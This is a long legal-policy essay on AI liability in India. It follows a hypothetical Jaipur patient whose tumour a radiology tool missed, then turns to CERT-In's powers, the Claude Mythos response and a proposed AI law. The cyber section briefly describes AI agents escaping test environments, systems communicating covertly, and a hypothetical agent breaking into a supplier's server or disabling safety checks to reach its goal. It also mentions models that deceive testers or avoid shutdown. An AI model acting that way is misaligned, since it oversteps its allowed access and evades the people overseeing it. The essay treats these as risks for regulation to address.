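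A Bengaluru company supplied the tool under its own brand. It had fine-tuned an American developer's image model, which means it trained the model further on its own collection of scans. The patient could therefore consider suing four parties.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the radiologist | A competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and the delay made her illness worse | Other competent radiologists would have missed it too |
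| Negligence, against the hospital | Its radiologist was negligent, or it chose or supervised the tool carelessly | It bought a licensed tool and left the decision to a qualified doctor |
| Breach of contract, against the hospital | It did not take the care it had promised | It promised a careful reading, and no reading is always right |
| Deficient service, against the hospital and the radiologist | She paid for a service that fell short of the required standard | The same as for negligence |
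| Product liability, against the supplier | The software is a product, it was defective, and the defect harmed her | The software is a service, and it performed as advertised |
| Negligence, against the model's developer | It owed her a duty of care and built the model carelessly | It never dealt with her, and the supplier changed the model |

### The radiologist and the hospital

Indian courts compare a doctor with an ordinarily competent member of the profession. The Supreme Court adopted this test from English law in *Jacob Mathew* (2005), so a radiologist has a defence if a responsible body of radiologists would have done the same.

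The negligence test is hard to apply to AI because professional habits are still forming. If most radiologists read a scan themselves before looking at the tool's marks, one who only glanced at a scan the tool had cleared is likely to be found negligent. If glancing becomes normal, it will be harder to call it negligent, even if it is a bad habit.

The patient will need another radiologist to testify that the tumour was visible. A tumour is much easier to find when you know it is there, as that expert does, so the defence may ask for a fairer test in which several radiologists read the scan mixed in with other scans. The hospital's computer logs could help either side by showing how long the original radiologist had the scan open.

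She must also show that the delay harmed her. If doctors could have cured 70% of patients like her at the time of the first scan but can cure only 30% now, she can argue that she would probably have recovered without the delay. If the figures were 45% and 15%, the hospital could reply that she would probably have died of the cancer anyway, even though the mistake removed two thirds of her chance of a cure. A court could compensate her for the lost chance itself, but the ordinary test depends only on what was more likely than not.

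The patient's easiest claim is against the hospital. In *Savita Garg* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a hospital is responsible for its doctors, including visiting ones, and that once a patient has made out an initial case, the hospital must show that it took proper care. In *Maharaja Agrasen Hospital* (2019), it held a hospital liable after doctors failed to screen a premature baby for an eye disease that blinded him. Missing a tumour is a similar failure. The hospital might also be negligent in its own right if it never tested the AI tool on scans from its own machine.

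She would probably take the hospital to a consumer commission, which is usually cheaper and simpler than a civil court. The Supreme Court confirmed in *V.P. Shantha* (1995) that paid medical treatment is a service under consumer law. The *Consumer Protection Act, 2019* defines a deficiency in service as any fault or shortcoming in the performance required by law or contract, including negligence that injures the consumer and deliberate withholding of relevant information. If the hospital knew that the tool did badly on its older scanner and didn't tell her, she has a second argument.

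The act excludes services that are free of charge, so a patient of a government hospital that treats everybody free would have to bring a civil suit instead. It also gives consumers only two years to complain, unless they had sufficient cause for the delay. The Supreme Court held in *V.N. Shrikhande* (2010) that when an injury is hidden, the two years start when the patient discovers it, or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. That helps a patient whose tumour the hospital missed, since the hospital had told her in its report that nothing was wrong.

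A contract claim adds little, because the hospital's basic promise is to take reasonable care. Contracts matter more for deciding who finally pays. Suppose a commission awards the patient ₹5 million, and the hospital's agreement with the supplier caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of ₹1.2 million. The hospital bears the other ₹3.8 million unless it can avoid the cap. Krishnamurthy, of the law firm AK & Partners, expects courts to compare such clauses with the supplier's marketing and its answers during the sale. A supplier that promoted the tool as accurate would then struggle to argue that the hospital had accepted missed tumours as an incidental risk.

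### Whether the supplier sold a product or a service

India's product liability rules took effect on 20 July 2020, according to TaxGuru. These rules could make the supplier pay the patient directly, even though she has no contract with it. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2023* notes that consumer commissions can also award punitive damages in these cases.

The Consumer Protection Act 2019 defines a product as an article, goods, substance or raw material "which may be in gaseous, liquid, or solid state". Software has no such physical state, which suggests that it is not a product. A patient harmed by an AI system can reply that "may be" only introduces examples, and that the Supreme Court held in *Tata Consultancy Services* (2005) that off-the-shelf software sold on a disk counts as goods. But that was a sales tax case, and a consumer commission need not follow it here. The act's definition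 of e-commerce mentions "digital products", which suggests that Parliament thought a product could be digital, but also that it knew how to include digital products explicitly when it wanted to.

Whether the tool counts as a product or a service may depend on how the hospital gets it. If it came built into the CT scanner, the scanner is a product and the software is a defective part of it. If the hospital installed the software on its own computers, the patient can rely on the tax case. If the hospital sends each scan to the supplier's servers and gets a result back, the supplier seems to be selling a service. Patients harmed by the same error in the same model could therefore have different claims.

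The act may still cover the supplier's service. Its definition of a consumer includes anyone who benefits from a service with the approval of whoever paid for it, so the patient can argue that the hospital hired the service for her benefit. The supplier would reply that the hospital bought it for a commercial purpose, which the act excludes. I think a commission would side with the patient only if it read that exclusion as applying to the hospital and not to her.

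If the software is a product, she must show a defect. The act covers manufacturing defects, defective design, inadequate instructions or warnings, and failure to match an express warranty. A single missed tumour doesn't prove any of these. If the supplier advertised that its tool finds 94% of lung tumours above a certain size, the tool would miss the other 6% even when working as promised.

Evidence from many patients would help her much more, but she has only her own scan and the hospital holds the rest. If the hospital's records show 200 confirmed tumours of that size, including hers, a tool that performed as promised should have found about 188. If it found only 170, the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance. She would not have to prove that the supplier was careless in making the promise, because the act makes a manufacturer liable for breaking an express warranty even without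 negligence.

The failure-to-warn claim is weaker because a manufacturer has a defence if the law allows only experts to use its product and the manufacturer took reasonable steps to warn them. A line about small tumours in the radiologist's manual might be enough, even though the patient never saw it.

She cannot sue the hospital or the radiologist as product sellers, because the act excludes professionals who use a product only incidentally while providing skill or opinion, so her claims against them remain claims about service.

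### The developer of the original model

Fine-tuning makes it harder to say whose mistake it was. Narendran (2026), in *India AI Note*, points out that a harmful output may come from a defect in the original model or from a later company's customisation, and that it may be impossible to tell which. The act treats the two differently, making manufacturers liable for defects and sellers liable if, for example, they had substantial control over design or testing.

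The Jaipur patient can avoid most of this problem. The Bengaluru supplier put its own mark on a tool that another company made, so the act counts the supplier as the manufacturer. The patient does not have to work out which company's training caused the miss. If the supplier had sold the tool under the American developer's brand, she could still sue the supplier when the developer is beyond the reach of Indian law or an Indian order cannot be enforced against it.

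The developer would be difficult to hold liable. It may count as a component manufacturer, but the act protects component manufacturers from failure-to-warn claims if they warned the company that bought the component. Under negligence law, she would have to show that the developer owed a duty to patients it did not know about. Her case would be reasonable if the developer promoted its model for medical imaging, but poor if its terms prohibited medical use and the supplier ignored them. She would also need training records from a company in another country. Chambers notes that opaque systems and complex supply chains make both fault and causation harder to prove.

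### What medical device rules and ethics guidelines add

According to Chambers, software that performs a clinical function may need approval as a medical device from the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, the national drug regulator. India extended its device rules to software in 2020. The rules sort devices into four risk classes, A to D, with stricter requirements for riskier devices. The regulator can suspend or cancel a manufacturer's licence.

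If the supplier had no licence, the patient could argue that the tool fell below a standard required by law and that the hospital was careless to buy it. A licence would not defeat her claim, because the act's exceptions to product liability don't include official approval, but it would help the hospital show that it had chosen the tool with care.

The device rules provide compensation for people injured in clinical trials of a device, but the patient was an ordinary customer. This gap mattered for Indian patients with faulty Johnson & Johnson hip implants. The government set a compensation formula for them in 2018, and the company contested it in the Delhi High Court. The company later offered ₹2.5 million each to some patients while the litigation continued.

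The Indian Council of Medical Research's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) is more direct about who should pay. The designer, developer or manufacturer may be responsible if a flaw in the technology caused the harm. The user or the organisation that deployed it may be responsible if the cause was defective implementation. The guidelines leave the proper use of the tool to the health professional, as with any other diagnostic aid. They also call for compensation when AI harms people, and for manufacturers to offer a way to complain.

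This division is sensible, but it assumes that somebody can identify the cause. Suppose the tool reports a suspicion score and by default flags anything above 40%. The hospital raises the threshold to 70% to reduce false alarms, so the tool does not flag the patient's tumour, which scored 55%. The hospital's implementation looks defective. But if the supplier suggested the change after other hospitals complained, it is harder to separate the hospital's role from the supplier's.

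The ICMR guidelines are non-binding, so the patient cannot claim money under them, but they could still influence a commission's view of reasonable care. ICMR advises testing a tool at every new site before use, telling patients about the AI, and giving them both opinions when the doctor and the tool disagree. A hospital that did none of these things would have to explain why. If the radiologist had suspected a tumour but dismissed the suspicion because the tool found nothing, the failure to tell the patient about the disagreement could be the patient's best evidence.

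### The argument that control decides who pays

Krishnamurthy argued in February 2026 that existing law covers liability for AI even without a dedicated statute. In her view, tort, contract, consumer, product liability and data protection law all place responsibility on the organisation that deploys the system. She expects liability to follow "attribution of control, not technological authorship". She therefore expects courts to stop companies from spreading the blame across an opaque algorithm and its outside suppliers, and to hold responsible whoever brought AI into the decision and presented itself as answerable for the result.

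She also expects courts to treat AI failures as foreseeable. A company would not avoid liability by arguing that it meant no harm or could not see how the model reached its output. The court would ask whether the company had audited the system for bias, kept a person involved and monitored the results after deployment. In the Jaipur hospital's case, it would ask whether the radiologist actually read the scan and whether anybody compared the tool's output with later diagnoses.

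The argument is a prediction, and Krishnamurthy cites no judgments for it. She writes that automation raises the standard of care under "existing jurisprudence", but her support for the control principle is a case study on AI governance and an industry handbook. Her footnote for the negligence point cites section 73 of the Contract Act, which deals with damages for breach of contract. Her table of offences lists imprisonment under section 43 of the IT Act, but that section makes a person who damages or enters a computer system without permission liable to pay compensation. Section 66 makes the same conduct a crime if the person acted dishonestly or fraudulently.

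Older judgments give some support to people harmed by AI systems. Under *Savita Garg*, a hospital cannot escape liability by blaming a visiting doctor, and a court could easily extend that reasoning to bought-in software. In January 2025 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that made the State Bank of India refund a customer after an online fraud, so customers do not bear every risk of online banking. However, that case depended partly on RBI rules about unauthorised transactions. In *Moffatt* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

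None of these is an Indian decision on compensation for an AI system's mistake. According to Chambers, no judicial decision had settled how negligence, strict liability or product liability applies to AI products as of May 2026. The closest recent cases do not all place responsibility on the deployer either. The Bombay High Court acted against the supplier of a voice-cloning tool in the singer Arijit Singh's case, and the Calcutta judge who considered ChatGPT asked for legislation to divide responsibility between developers and users.

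Other lawyers are more cautious. Chambers expects responsibility to depend on each party's role, with developers exposed for poor design, operators for careless deployment and users for misuse. Narendran thinks attribution of responsibility "blurs" across the companies involved. Jhingan (2026), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines*, emphasises the gaps the drafting committee admitted. She suggests that courts might use the committee's seven principles when interpreting existing duties of care, which would give the non-binding guidelines some indirect force.

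Krishnamurthy is probably right about the Jaipur hospital, mainly because Indian law already made hospitals responsible for their staff and equipment. Her principle is less useful when it is clear who controls the AI system but doubtful that the victim has a legal claim. Suppose the woman had described her cough to a free general-purpose chatbot, which told her not to worry, and she had put off the scan for a year. The chatbot's owner clearly controls it, but consumer law may not apply because the service is free, and software may not count as a product. She would have to sue for negligence and overcome the argument that a notice had told her to see a doctor.

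The principle also does not help if everyone was careful. If the hospital tested and monitored the tool, the radiologist read the scan properly, and the tumour was very hard to see, the patient gets no compensation under negligence law. Existing law settles her claim, so there is no legal vacuum, but she bears the whole loss.

### Graded liability

The drafting committee's own proposal was graded liability, based on function, risk and care. It left the details for later.

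The committee illustrates proportionate responsibility mostly with compliance measures, such as transparency reports, audits and channels for complaints. These might prevent another missed tumour or help the patient find out what happened, but none of them would provide her with compensation. The committee wants to settle classification and liability by amending the IT Act, whose liability rules mainly concern online content, computer misuse and data security. The Consumer Protection Act covers defective products, but the committee proposed no change to that Act's definition of a product.

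The proposal also does not specify whether "graded" refers to each company's share of the compensation. Suppose the patient's loss is ₹6 million and a court blames the hospital for half, the supplier for 30% and the developer for 20%. If each pays only its own share and the American developer ignores the order, she is ₹1.2 million short. Under the existing rule, a person injured jointly by several negligent parties can collect the full amount from any one of them and leave them to settle their contributions among themselves. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a road accident in *Khenyei* (2015). Graded liability could therefore leave her worse off than under current law, unless Parliament kept that rule for victims and applied the grades only between the companies.

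Two of the three factors can also conflict. A cancer tool's high risk suggests heavier responsibility, but its supplier may have taken great care, which suggests lighter responsibility. The committee noted the RBI committee's tolerance for first errors but did not settle whether that approach belongs in medicine, where a first error may be fatal. Jhingan reads the Guidelines as accepting that some probabilistic failures will occur despite due diligence. That is a fair reason not to penalize a careful company, but it does not explain why the patient should bear the loss.

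### Fault, strict liability and the burden of proof

Parliament could keep the present emphasis on fault, make companies pay regardless of fault, or keep fault as the test but require companies to prove they were careful.

The argument for fault-based liability is that it rewards precautions, because a hospital that tests its tool and trains its radiologists has a defence that a careless one lacks. It also holds hospitals to the same standard whether or not they use AI, which matters if the tool saves lives. Suppose there are 1,000 tumours in 100,000 scans, and radiologists find 850 without the tool and 920 with it. If hospitals had to pay for every miss when they used AI, but only for negligent misses when they didn't, some would drop the tool and miss 70 more tumours per 100,000 scans.

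Strict liability spares a patient from having to investigate a model she cannot inspect, and it puts the cost on companies that can spread it through prices or insurance. In the same example, paying ₹3 million for each of the 80 missed tumours would cost ₹240 million, or ₹2,400 per scan, which is more than half of what the Jaipur patient paid for her scan. A fixed payment of ₹500,000 per missed tumour would cost ₹400 per scan. That is much easier to absorb, but it would cover only a small part of a seriously ill patient's loss.

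India already has two kinds of strict liability. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1987 *M.C. Mehta* case, which followed a gas leak in Delhi, that companies carrying on hazardous activities are absolutely liable for accidents. Chambers suggests that a court might apply similar reasoning to autonomous systems that create inherently dangerous risks. A tool that reads cancer scans probably does not qualify, since the danger comes from the disease. Road accident law is a closer model. A vehicle's owner or insurer must pay ₹500,000 for a death and ₹250,000 for a grievous injury without proof of fault. Compulsory insurance supports this scheme, but there is no equivalent for diagnostic software.

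Reversing the burden of proof would be a smaller change. The supplier has the test results and the hospital has the logs, while the patient has only a letter saying that her lungs are clear. Indian law already shifts the burden in some situations, as *Savita Garg* did for hospitals. Under the Consumer Protection Act, a company that guarantees its product's performance without an adequate test commits an unfair trade practice, and if it claims to have done the test, it must prove that. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive goes further by expressly covering software and letting a court presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

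The objection to reversing the burden of proof is that some careful companies would lose cases because they could not explain an opaque model's mistake. A small supplier might settle weak claims to avoid paying for experts, and doctors might order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. Parliament could limit these problems by requiring companies to prove only what they control, such as how they tested the tool at that hospital and how they responded to earlier misses, but not why the model missed a particular tumour.

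That seems the best starting point for medical AI. It deals with the patient's main difficulty, which is getting evidence, and gives hospitals a reason to keep good records. It would work properly against suppliers only if Parliament also defined software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's servers. Neither change needs a dedicated AI law. Patients whose tumours were missed even though everyone took care would still get nothing. To compensate them, India would need a no-fault fund, which should probably also cover mistakes by radiologists working without AI.

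## Cyberattacks and loss of control over advanced AI models

The Jaipur patient had an injury, a hospital to sue and a scan that proved the mistake. The law is harder to apply when a model is dangerous but has not yet hurt anybody. For example, an American developer might find in testing that its new model can break into the software Indian electricity companies use to run their networks. Even if the developer plans to sell access worldwide next month, no Indian has a claim against it yet, and the police have no crime to investigate.

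A model could also do damage that nobody intended. The drafting committee warned in the Guidelines that AI systems might set up covert ways to communicate with each other and cause "disruptive loss of control". Ten months later, the committee's chairman co-wrote *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), which describes a string of incidents that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of their testing environments.

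The committee matched no statute to either risk in its table of harms. Existing law covers a good deal of what happens after an attack but much less of what happens before one.

### Hacking offences and protected systems

If a gang uses the new model to cut off the power in Indore, prosecutors could charge it with several offences. Section 66 of the *Information Technology Act, 2000* punishes dishonest or fraudulent hacking with up to three years in prison. Section 66F, on cyberterrorism, allows a life sentence if the gang meant to threaten India's security or terrorise people. Both sections apply regardless of the tools used. The Act also covers offences committed outside India by anyone, if they involve a computer in India, but the police would need another country's help to arrest a gang abroad.

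Critical infrastructure has extra protection. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that, under section 70, the government can designate a computer system as protected if its failure would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or public order. Breaking into a protected system carries up to ten years in prison. Its operator must also meet standards for audits and monitoring, which the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) supervises. These duties cover AI that the operator installs in the system, so they are the nearest thing India has to binding safety rules for AI in a power grid. However, they apply to the electricity company and not to the AI's developer, unless the developer runs a protected system itself.

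The developer is hard to prosecute for the gang's attack because a prosecutor would have to show that it acted dishonestly or fraudulently. That is unlikely if it sold a general-purpose model and tried to prevent misuse. A victim could still claim compensation from the developer under Section 43, which covers anyone who "provides any assistance" to unlawful access.

Loss of control fits these offences even less well. If the electricity company told an AI agent to reduce repair delays, the agent might break into a supplier's server to move the company's order up the queue. Nobody at the company would have acted dishonestly, so section 66 would probably not apply. The supplier could still seek compensation under section 43, whose clause on unauthorised access does not require intent, but it would have to persuade an adjudicator that the company had gained access through its agent. If the agent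 instead disabled safety checks on the company's own network, there might be no unlawful access.

### What companies must report to CERT-In

CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyber incidents, has the strongest existing powers over these risks. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies, data centres, intermediaries and government bodies to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing them. The list includes attacks on critical infrastructure, unauthorised access and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. The electricity company would therefore have to report the gang's attack, and probably the agent's break-in too.

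The six-hour reporting period starts only when somebody notices the incident, which may be months after it began. Companies must keep system logs for a rolling 180 days. If an intruder entered the network on 1 January and the company noticed on 1 August, it could already have lawfully deleted the logs from before 2 February, including the record of how the intruder got in.

Ignoring CERT-In can lead to up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. Mondaq noted that the maximum fine was ₹100,000 when the directions came out, and Parliament raised it to ₹10 million in 2023. That is still a small sum for a large AI company, but the threat of prison matters to managers who live in India.

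The list does not include dangerous test results. If the American developer finds in testing that the model can attack power networks, nobody has gained unauthorised access to anything, so the developer has no incident to report. The same is true if the model deceives its testers or tries to avoid being switched off.

### Powers over a model before its release

The government might want to do four things about a risky model, and its existing powers become weaker the earlier it tries to act.

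| Aim | Closest existing power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | CERT-In's 2026 guidelines for technology providers | They are advice |
| Obtain the developer's test results | CERT-In's power to demand information | The demand must serve CERT-In's cybersecurity functions, and is hard to enforce abroad |
| Stop people in India from using the model | Blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act | Downloaded copies keep working |
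| Stop an electricity company from using an agent | CERT-In's directions, or the rules on protected systems | CERT-In's order must relate to a cyber incident, and the rules cover only designated systems |

India has no general law requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them there. The nearest official text is CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026), issued on 10 June for foreign and Indian technology providers. CERT-In wants providers to check all software, cloud components and APIs for security before release. These checks are meant to find flaws that would let somebody attack the product, so a model can pass them and still be very good at attacking other products. CERT-In also advises providers to prevent the misuse of AI for writing malicious code, but it sets no test that a model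 has to pass, and the document's chapter on enforcement contains no penalties.

CERT-In has a better chance of getting information. The IT Act allows it to demand information from companies "and any other person" for its work, which includes forecasting cyber incidents. It could argue that it cannot forecast attacks on Indian power networks without seeing the developer's test results. The developer would reply that the 2022 directions require companies to provide information for responding to and preventing cyber incidents, and that an unreleased model is not an incident. CERT-In's argument seems reasonable for a model with known hacking abilities, but weak for one whose main danger is that it deceives its testers.

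The 2022 directions apply to firms that offer services in India, wherever they are based (Internet Society, 2022). But they are hard to enforce against many providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because these providers do not register in India and sell to Indians from abroad. The IT secretary, S. Krishnan, acknowledged this problem in July (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). An AI developer with an Indian office and large Indian customers has more to lose by not complying than a VPN company does.

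### Blocking a model

Section 69A lets the government order internet providers, app stores and other intermediaries to block public access to online information. The grounds include national security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. The government used this power to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020, so it could presumably block a chatbot's app and website too. It would need to explain why the model threatened security or public order, which is easier to do if the model attacks power networks than if it is only unreliable.

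A block keeps out ordinary users, but a gang can get around it by using a VPN or operating from another country. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), a block doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. The section also covers only access "by the public", so it is poorly suited to models that the developer supplies privately to one Indian company or runs only in its own laboratory. The government can use the section to block a model, but not to order the developer to test or repair it.

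Officials often get what they want through less formal requests. In mid-2026 the government asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people used them to disable electric rickshaws remotely. When WhatsApp announced optional usernames that June, MeitY feared that cybercriminals would misuse them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ministry gave WhatsApp three days to explain why it should not face action under section 79 and the IT Rules, and asked it to delay the Indian launch until the ministry finished consulting.

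The WhatsApp notice is the closest recent example of a pause before release, but it would be hard to repeat with an AI model. WhatsApp carries other people's messages and has a safe harbour it could lose. AI developers may have no safe harbour for a model's output, so threatening to remove it would put little pressure on them. The March 2024 advisory, which MeitY withdrew, was a broader attempt to control releases.

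### The AI Safety Institute and the incident database

The committee expected the AI Safety Institute to carry out testing and give advice, but Parliament has given it no legal powers for this work. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government spending programme, and cannot demand access to a model, enter a laboratory or stop a release. If an American developer declines to cooperate, the institute can test the public version after launch, as any customer can.

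India's institute could be effective without legal powers. Britain's also started without them, and leading developers still let it test models before release, partly because its staff could tell them something useful. Providing useful findings takes money and specialists. When India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it allotted about ₹205 million of ₹104 billion, or 0.2%, to the part of the programme that later included the institute. Britain's first grant to the body that became its institute was £100 million, roughly fifty times as much.

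The Indian institute is also spread thinly. In Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, Vaishnaw described it as "a virtual network of institutions", each working on its own problem, and gave the example of a team at IIT Jodhpur that builds deepfake detectors. This is a sensible way to fund research, but a developer that wants a model tested in two weeks needs one office with secure computers and the authority to sign a confidentiality agreement. The title of an October opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), implies that India has none.

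The proposed AI incident database would also cover harms that are not cyber incidents, such as a medical tool that misses tumours. The committee wanted companies to report voluntarily, confidentially and without the threat of penalties. It suggested a central database connected to smaller ones run by regulators, with a secure section for classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. The telecoms standards body has drafted a common format for reports from its sector. The action plan lists the database as a medium-term item but gives no dates.

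Voluntary reporting should produce more candid accounts of small failures. It is less reliable for the most serious ones, because a developer whose agent has escaped its test environment may fear for its reputation even if no regulator can fine it. Aviation regulators address this by requiring reports of serious incidents and leaving reports of minor ones voluntary. India could do the same by adding a few AI incidents to CERT-In's existing list of reportable incidents, such as an agent gaining access its operator never gave it. This would not require a new act if the incidents concerned cybersecurity.

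### India's response to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Australian cybersecurity agency ASD (2026). *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, explains that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems.

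India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, led talks on what this meant for financial security, according to Vision IAS's *Cert-In warns of Claude Mythos disruptions, issues guidelines for companies* (2026). CERT-In published a high-severity advisory on 26 April, less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The agency warned that such models could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*.

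CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), published a month later, contains the agency's fullest advice. AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack, so most of the advice is about responding quickly. The blueprint advises companies to fix or contain a flaw in their internal systems within one day if attackers are already exploiting it, within three days if it is critical and affects important systems, and within five days if it is high-severity. For AI agents, it recommends fixed limits on what they may do, continuous monitoring, and a way to override them or shut them down in an emergency. This advice on agents is more specific than anything the drafting committee wrote about loss of control.

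CERT-In's June guidelines give software suppliers seven days to produce a fix for a high-severity flaw that AI could probably exploit in ordinary IT systems. The period is 15 to 30 days for equipment that controls a power network, because a hasty fix could itself cause a blackout. The electricity company may therefore have to contain a flaw for weeks before it can repair it, for example by disconnecting the affected system from the internet.

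These deadlines are only indicative. According to the law firm JSA (2026), CERT-In's authority for the Blueprint comes from section 70B, which lets it issue guidelines and binding directions. CERT-In could therefore make some of the deadlines compulsory without going to Parliament. The deadlines may carry some weight even if they remain advisory. Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) calls preparation for AI incidents "increasingly a baseline compliance expectation", and a court could use the Blueprint to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

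CERT-In also wanted to use the model for defence. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that in early July India was seeking access to Mythos to test critical infrastructure, and was in talks with the United States about joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations access to the model. CERT-In has since obtained access and is running controlled tests on limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The RBI's tighter security rules for payment companies followed in November.

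This response supports relying on existing law for cyber defence. One agency used its existing powers to produce an advisory, a detailed plan and supplier guidelines in nine weeks, while SEBI spent over a year on general principles for AI. But the agency's documents only advised possible victims and their suppliers. Anthropic voluntarily held the model back, and India negotiated access. Indian law would not have required a less cautious developer to hold its model back.

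### Whether India could set terms for foreign developers

The case against licensing advanced models starts with the fact that most of the strongest ones come from the United States and China. India's strategy does not aim to compete on size. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the AI chapter of the government's Economic Survey, argues that limited capital, computing power and energy make it inefficient to pursue scale for its own sake. When the Guidelines came out, the IndiaAI Mission was supporting four start-ups to build Indian models. A licensing system would burden these start-ups first, although their models are not the ones most likely to break into a power network.

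Requiring a licence could also leave India less safe for a time. If officials took three months to approve a model that finds software flaws, attackers abroad could use it against Indian companies before those companies could use it to find the flaws themselves.

The opposing view is that India can bargain with access to its market. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) argues that Indian legislation could immediately shape AI safety in three ways. A developer that wants Indian subscribers, banks and government contracts will accept some conditions, as foreign companies already do on payments and telecoms. Ravindran and Joshi want independent checks of AI systems and tiered rules on access to them, although Ravindran's own committee had preferred voluntary measures. By November the government was considering compulsory safety tests for powerful models before launch, according to Akila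 News (2026), a Gujarati outlet.

How much India can require of AI developers depends on how burdensome compliance is. Developers could easily send CERT-In the results of tests they have already done, or report serious incidents within a few days. Requiring a separate Indian approval for every new version would be much more burdensome, and a developer might launch in India late or not at all. India would also need an institute able to judge the tests, which it does not yet have. India should first require disclosure and create a narrow power to suspend a service that poses a serious danger, then consider compulsory Indian tests once the institute has the staff for them.

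India cannot use market access to influence a developer that publishes its model's weights and sells nothing in India. A gang could download such a model and use it to attack the Indore power network. MP-IDSA recommends that India update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. This is slow and expensive, but it protects the network against attacks that use any model, including models Indian regulators never see.

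## The government's move towards a dedicated AI law

India's government opposed a dedicated AI law at the start of 2026, but by October it was promising to consult on one. It has not yet published the consultation paper or a draft bill, so the only information about the proposed law comes from statements by ministers and officials.

### December 2025 to April 2026

IT secretary S. Krishnan told an industry meeting on 16 December 2025 that "my own inclination always is to avoid putting in a new law". He said India already had many laws, and he preferred to deal with AI through acts such as the DPDP Act, according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

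Three days later, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, gave the government's formal position to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. He said the Guidelines held that India did not need a new "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that applies across sectors, "at this stage", and that this was in line with the government's overall approach. In the official record, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he also confirmed that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The record's headline is hard to defend, because a non-binding document cannot forbid anyone to deploy a high-risk system, and without audits nobody would check whether they had.

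The first official call for a law came from Parliament. On 30 March 2026, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, made up of MPs from both houses and chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the ruling party, presented *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The committee urged the government to "explore the possibility" of comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI, and to consider age limits on some platforms. This recommendation takes up one sentence near the end of more than 200 pages, and Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) overstated it in the heading "Parliamentary Panel Calls for Comprehensive AI Law". The committee's main reason was that several other countries had passed binding laws, and it did not identify a gap in Indian law that an AI act would fill.

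The MPs also told MeitY to speed up its draft rules on deepfakes, although the rules had taken effect five weeks earlier. In its evidence, the home ministry listed "transparency in automated decision-making" among the duties in the DPDP Act, but the act has no specific rule on automated decisions. The agriculture ministry reported that farmers were reluctant to use AI partly because nobody knew who would be liable if a system recommended the wrong dose of fertiliser and the crop failed.

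MeitY had told the MPs that existing laws were sufficient, according to *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* (Singh, 2026), but within a month officials were describing a new legal framework. On 13 April MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), a committee of ministers and senior officials. On 29 April *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the group was expected to push for a unified framework covering every company that offers AI in India, including the developers of language models and chatbots. One official said that rules existed for internet companies but that AI "presents a different set of challenges". The officials were anonymous, and the group's terms of reference mention only studying the need for legal amendments, so the report is evidence of official thinking rather than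 of a settled policy.

### July to December 2026

Krishnan publicly changed his position on 3 July. He said the government had always planned to consider AI regulation when the time was right, and "now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He still thought existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) also reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said in June that the IT Act was much older than the current AI boom and that India might need a new legal framework. On 9 July, Krishnan said the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026).

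On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that it would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, the government's term for combining legal duties with technical tools such as deepfake detectors. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he was going to ask his ministry for a "regulation-focused" paper, which suggests that work on it was at an early stage. He also said industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks.

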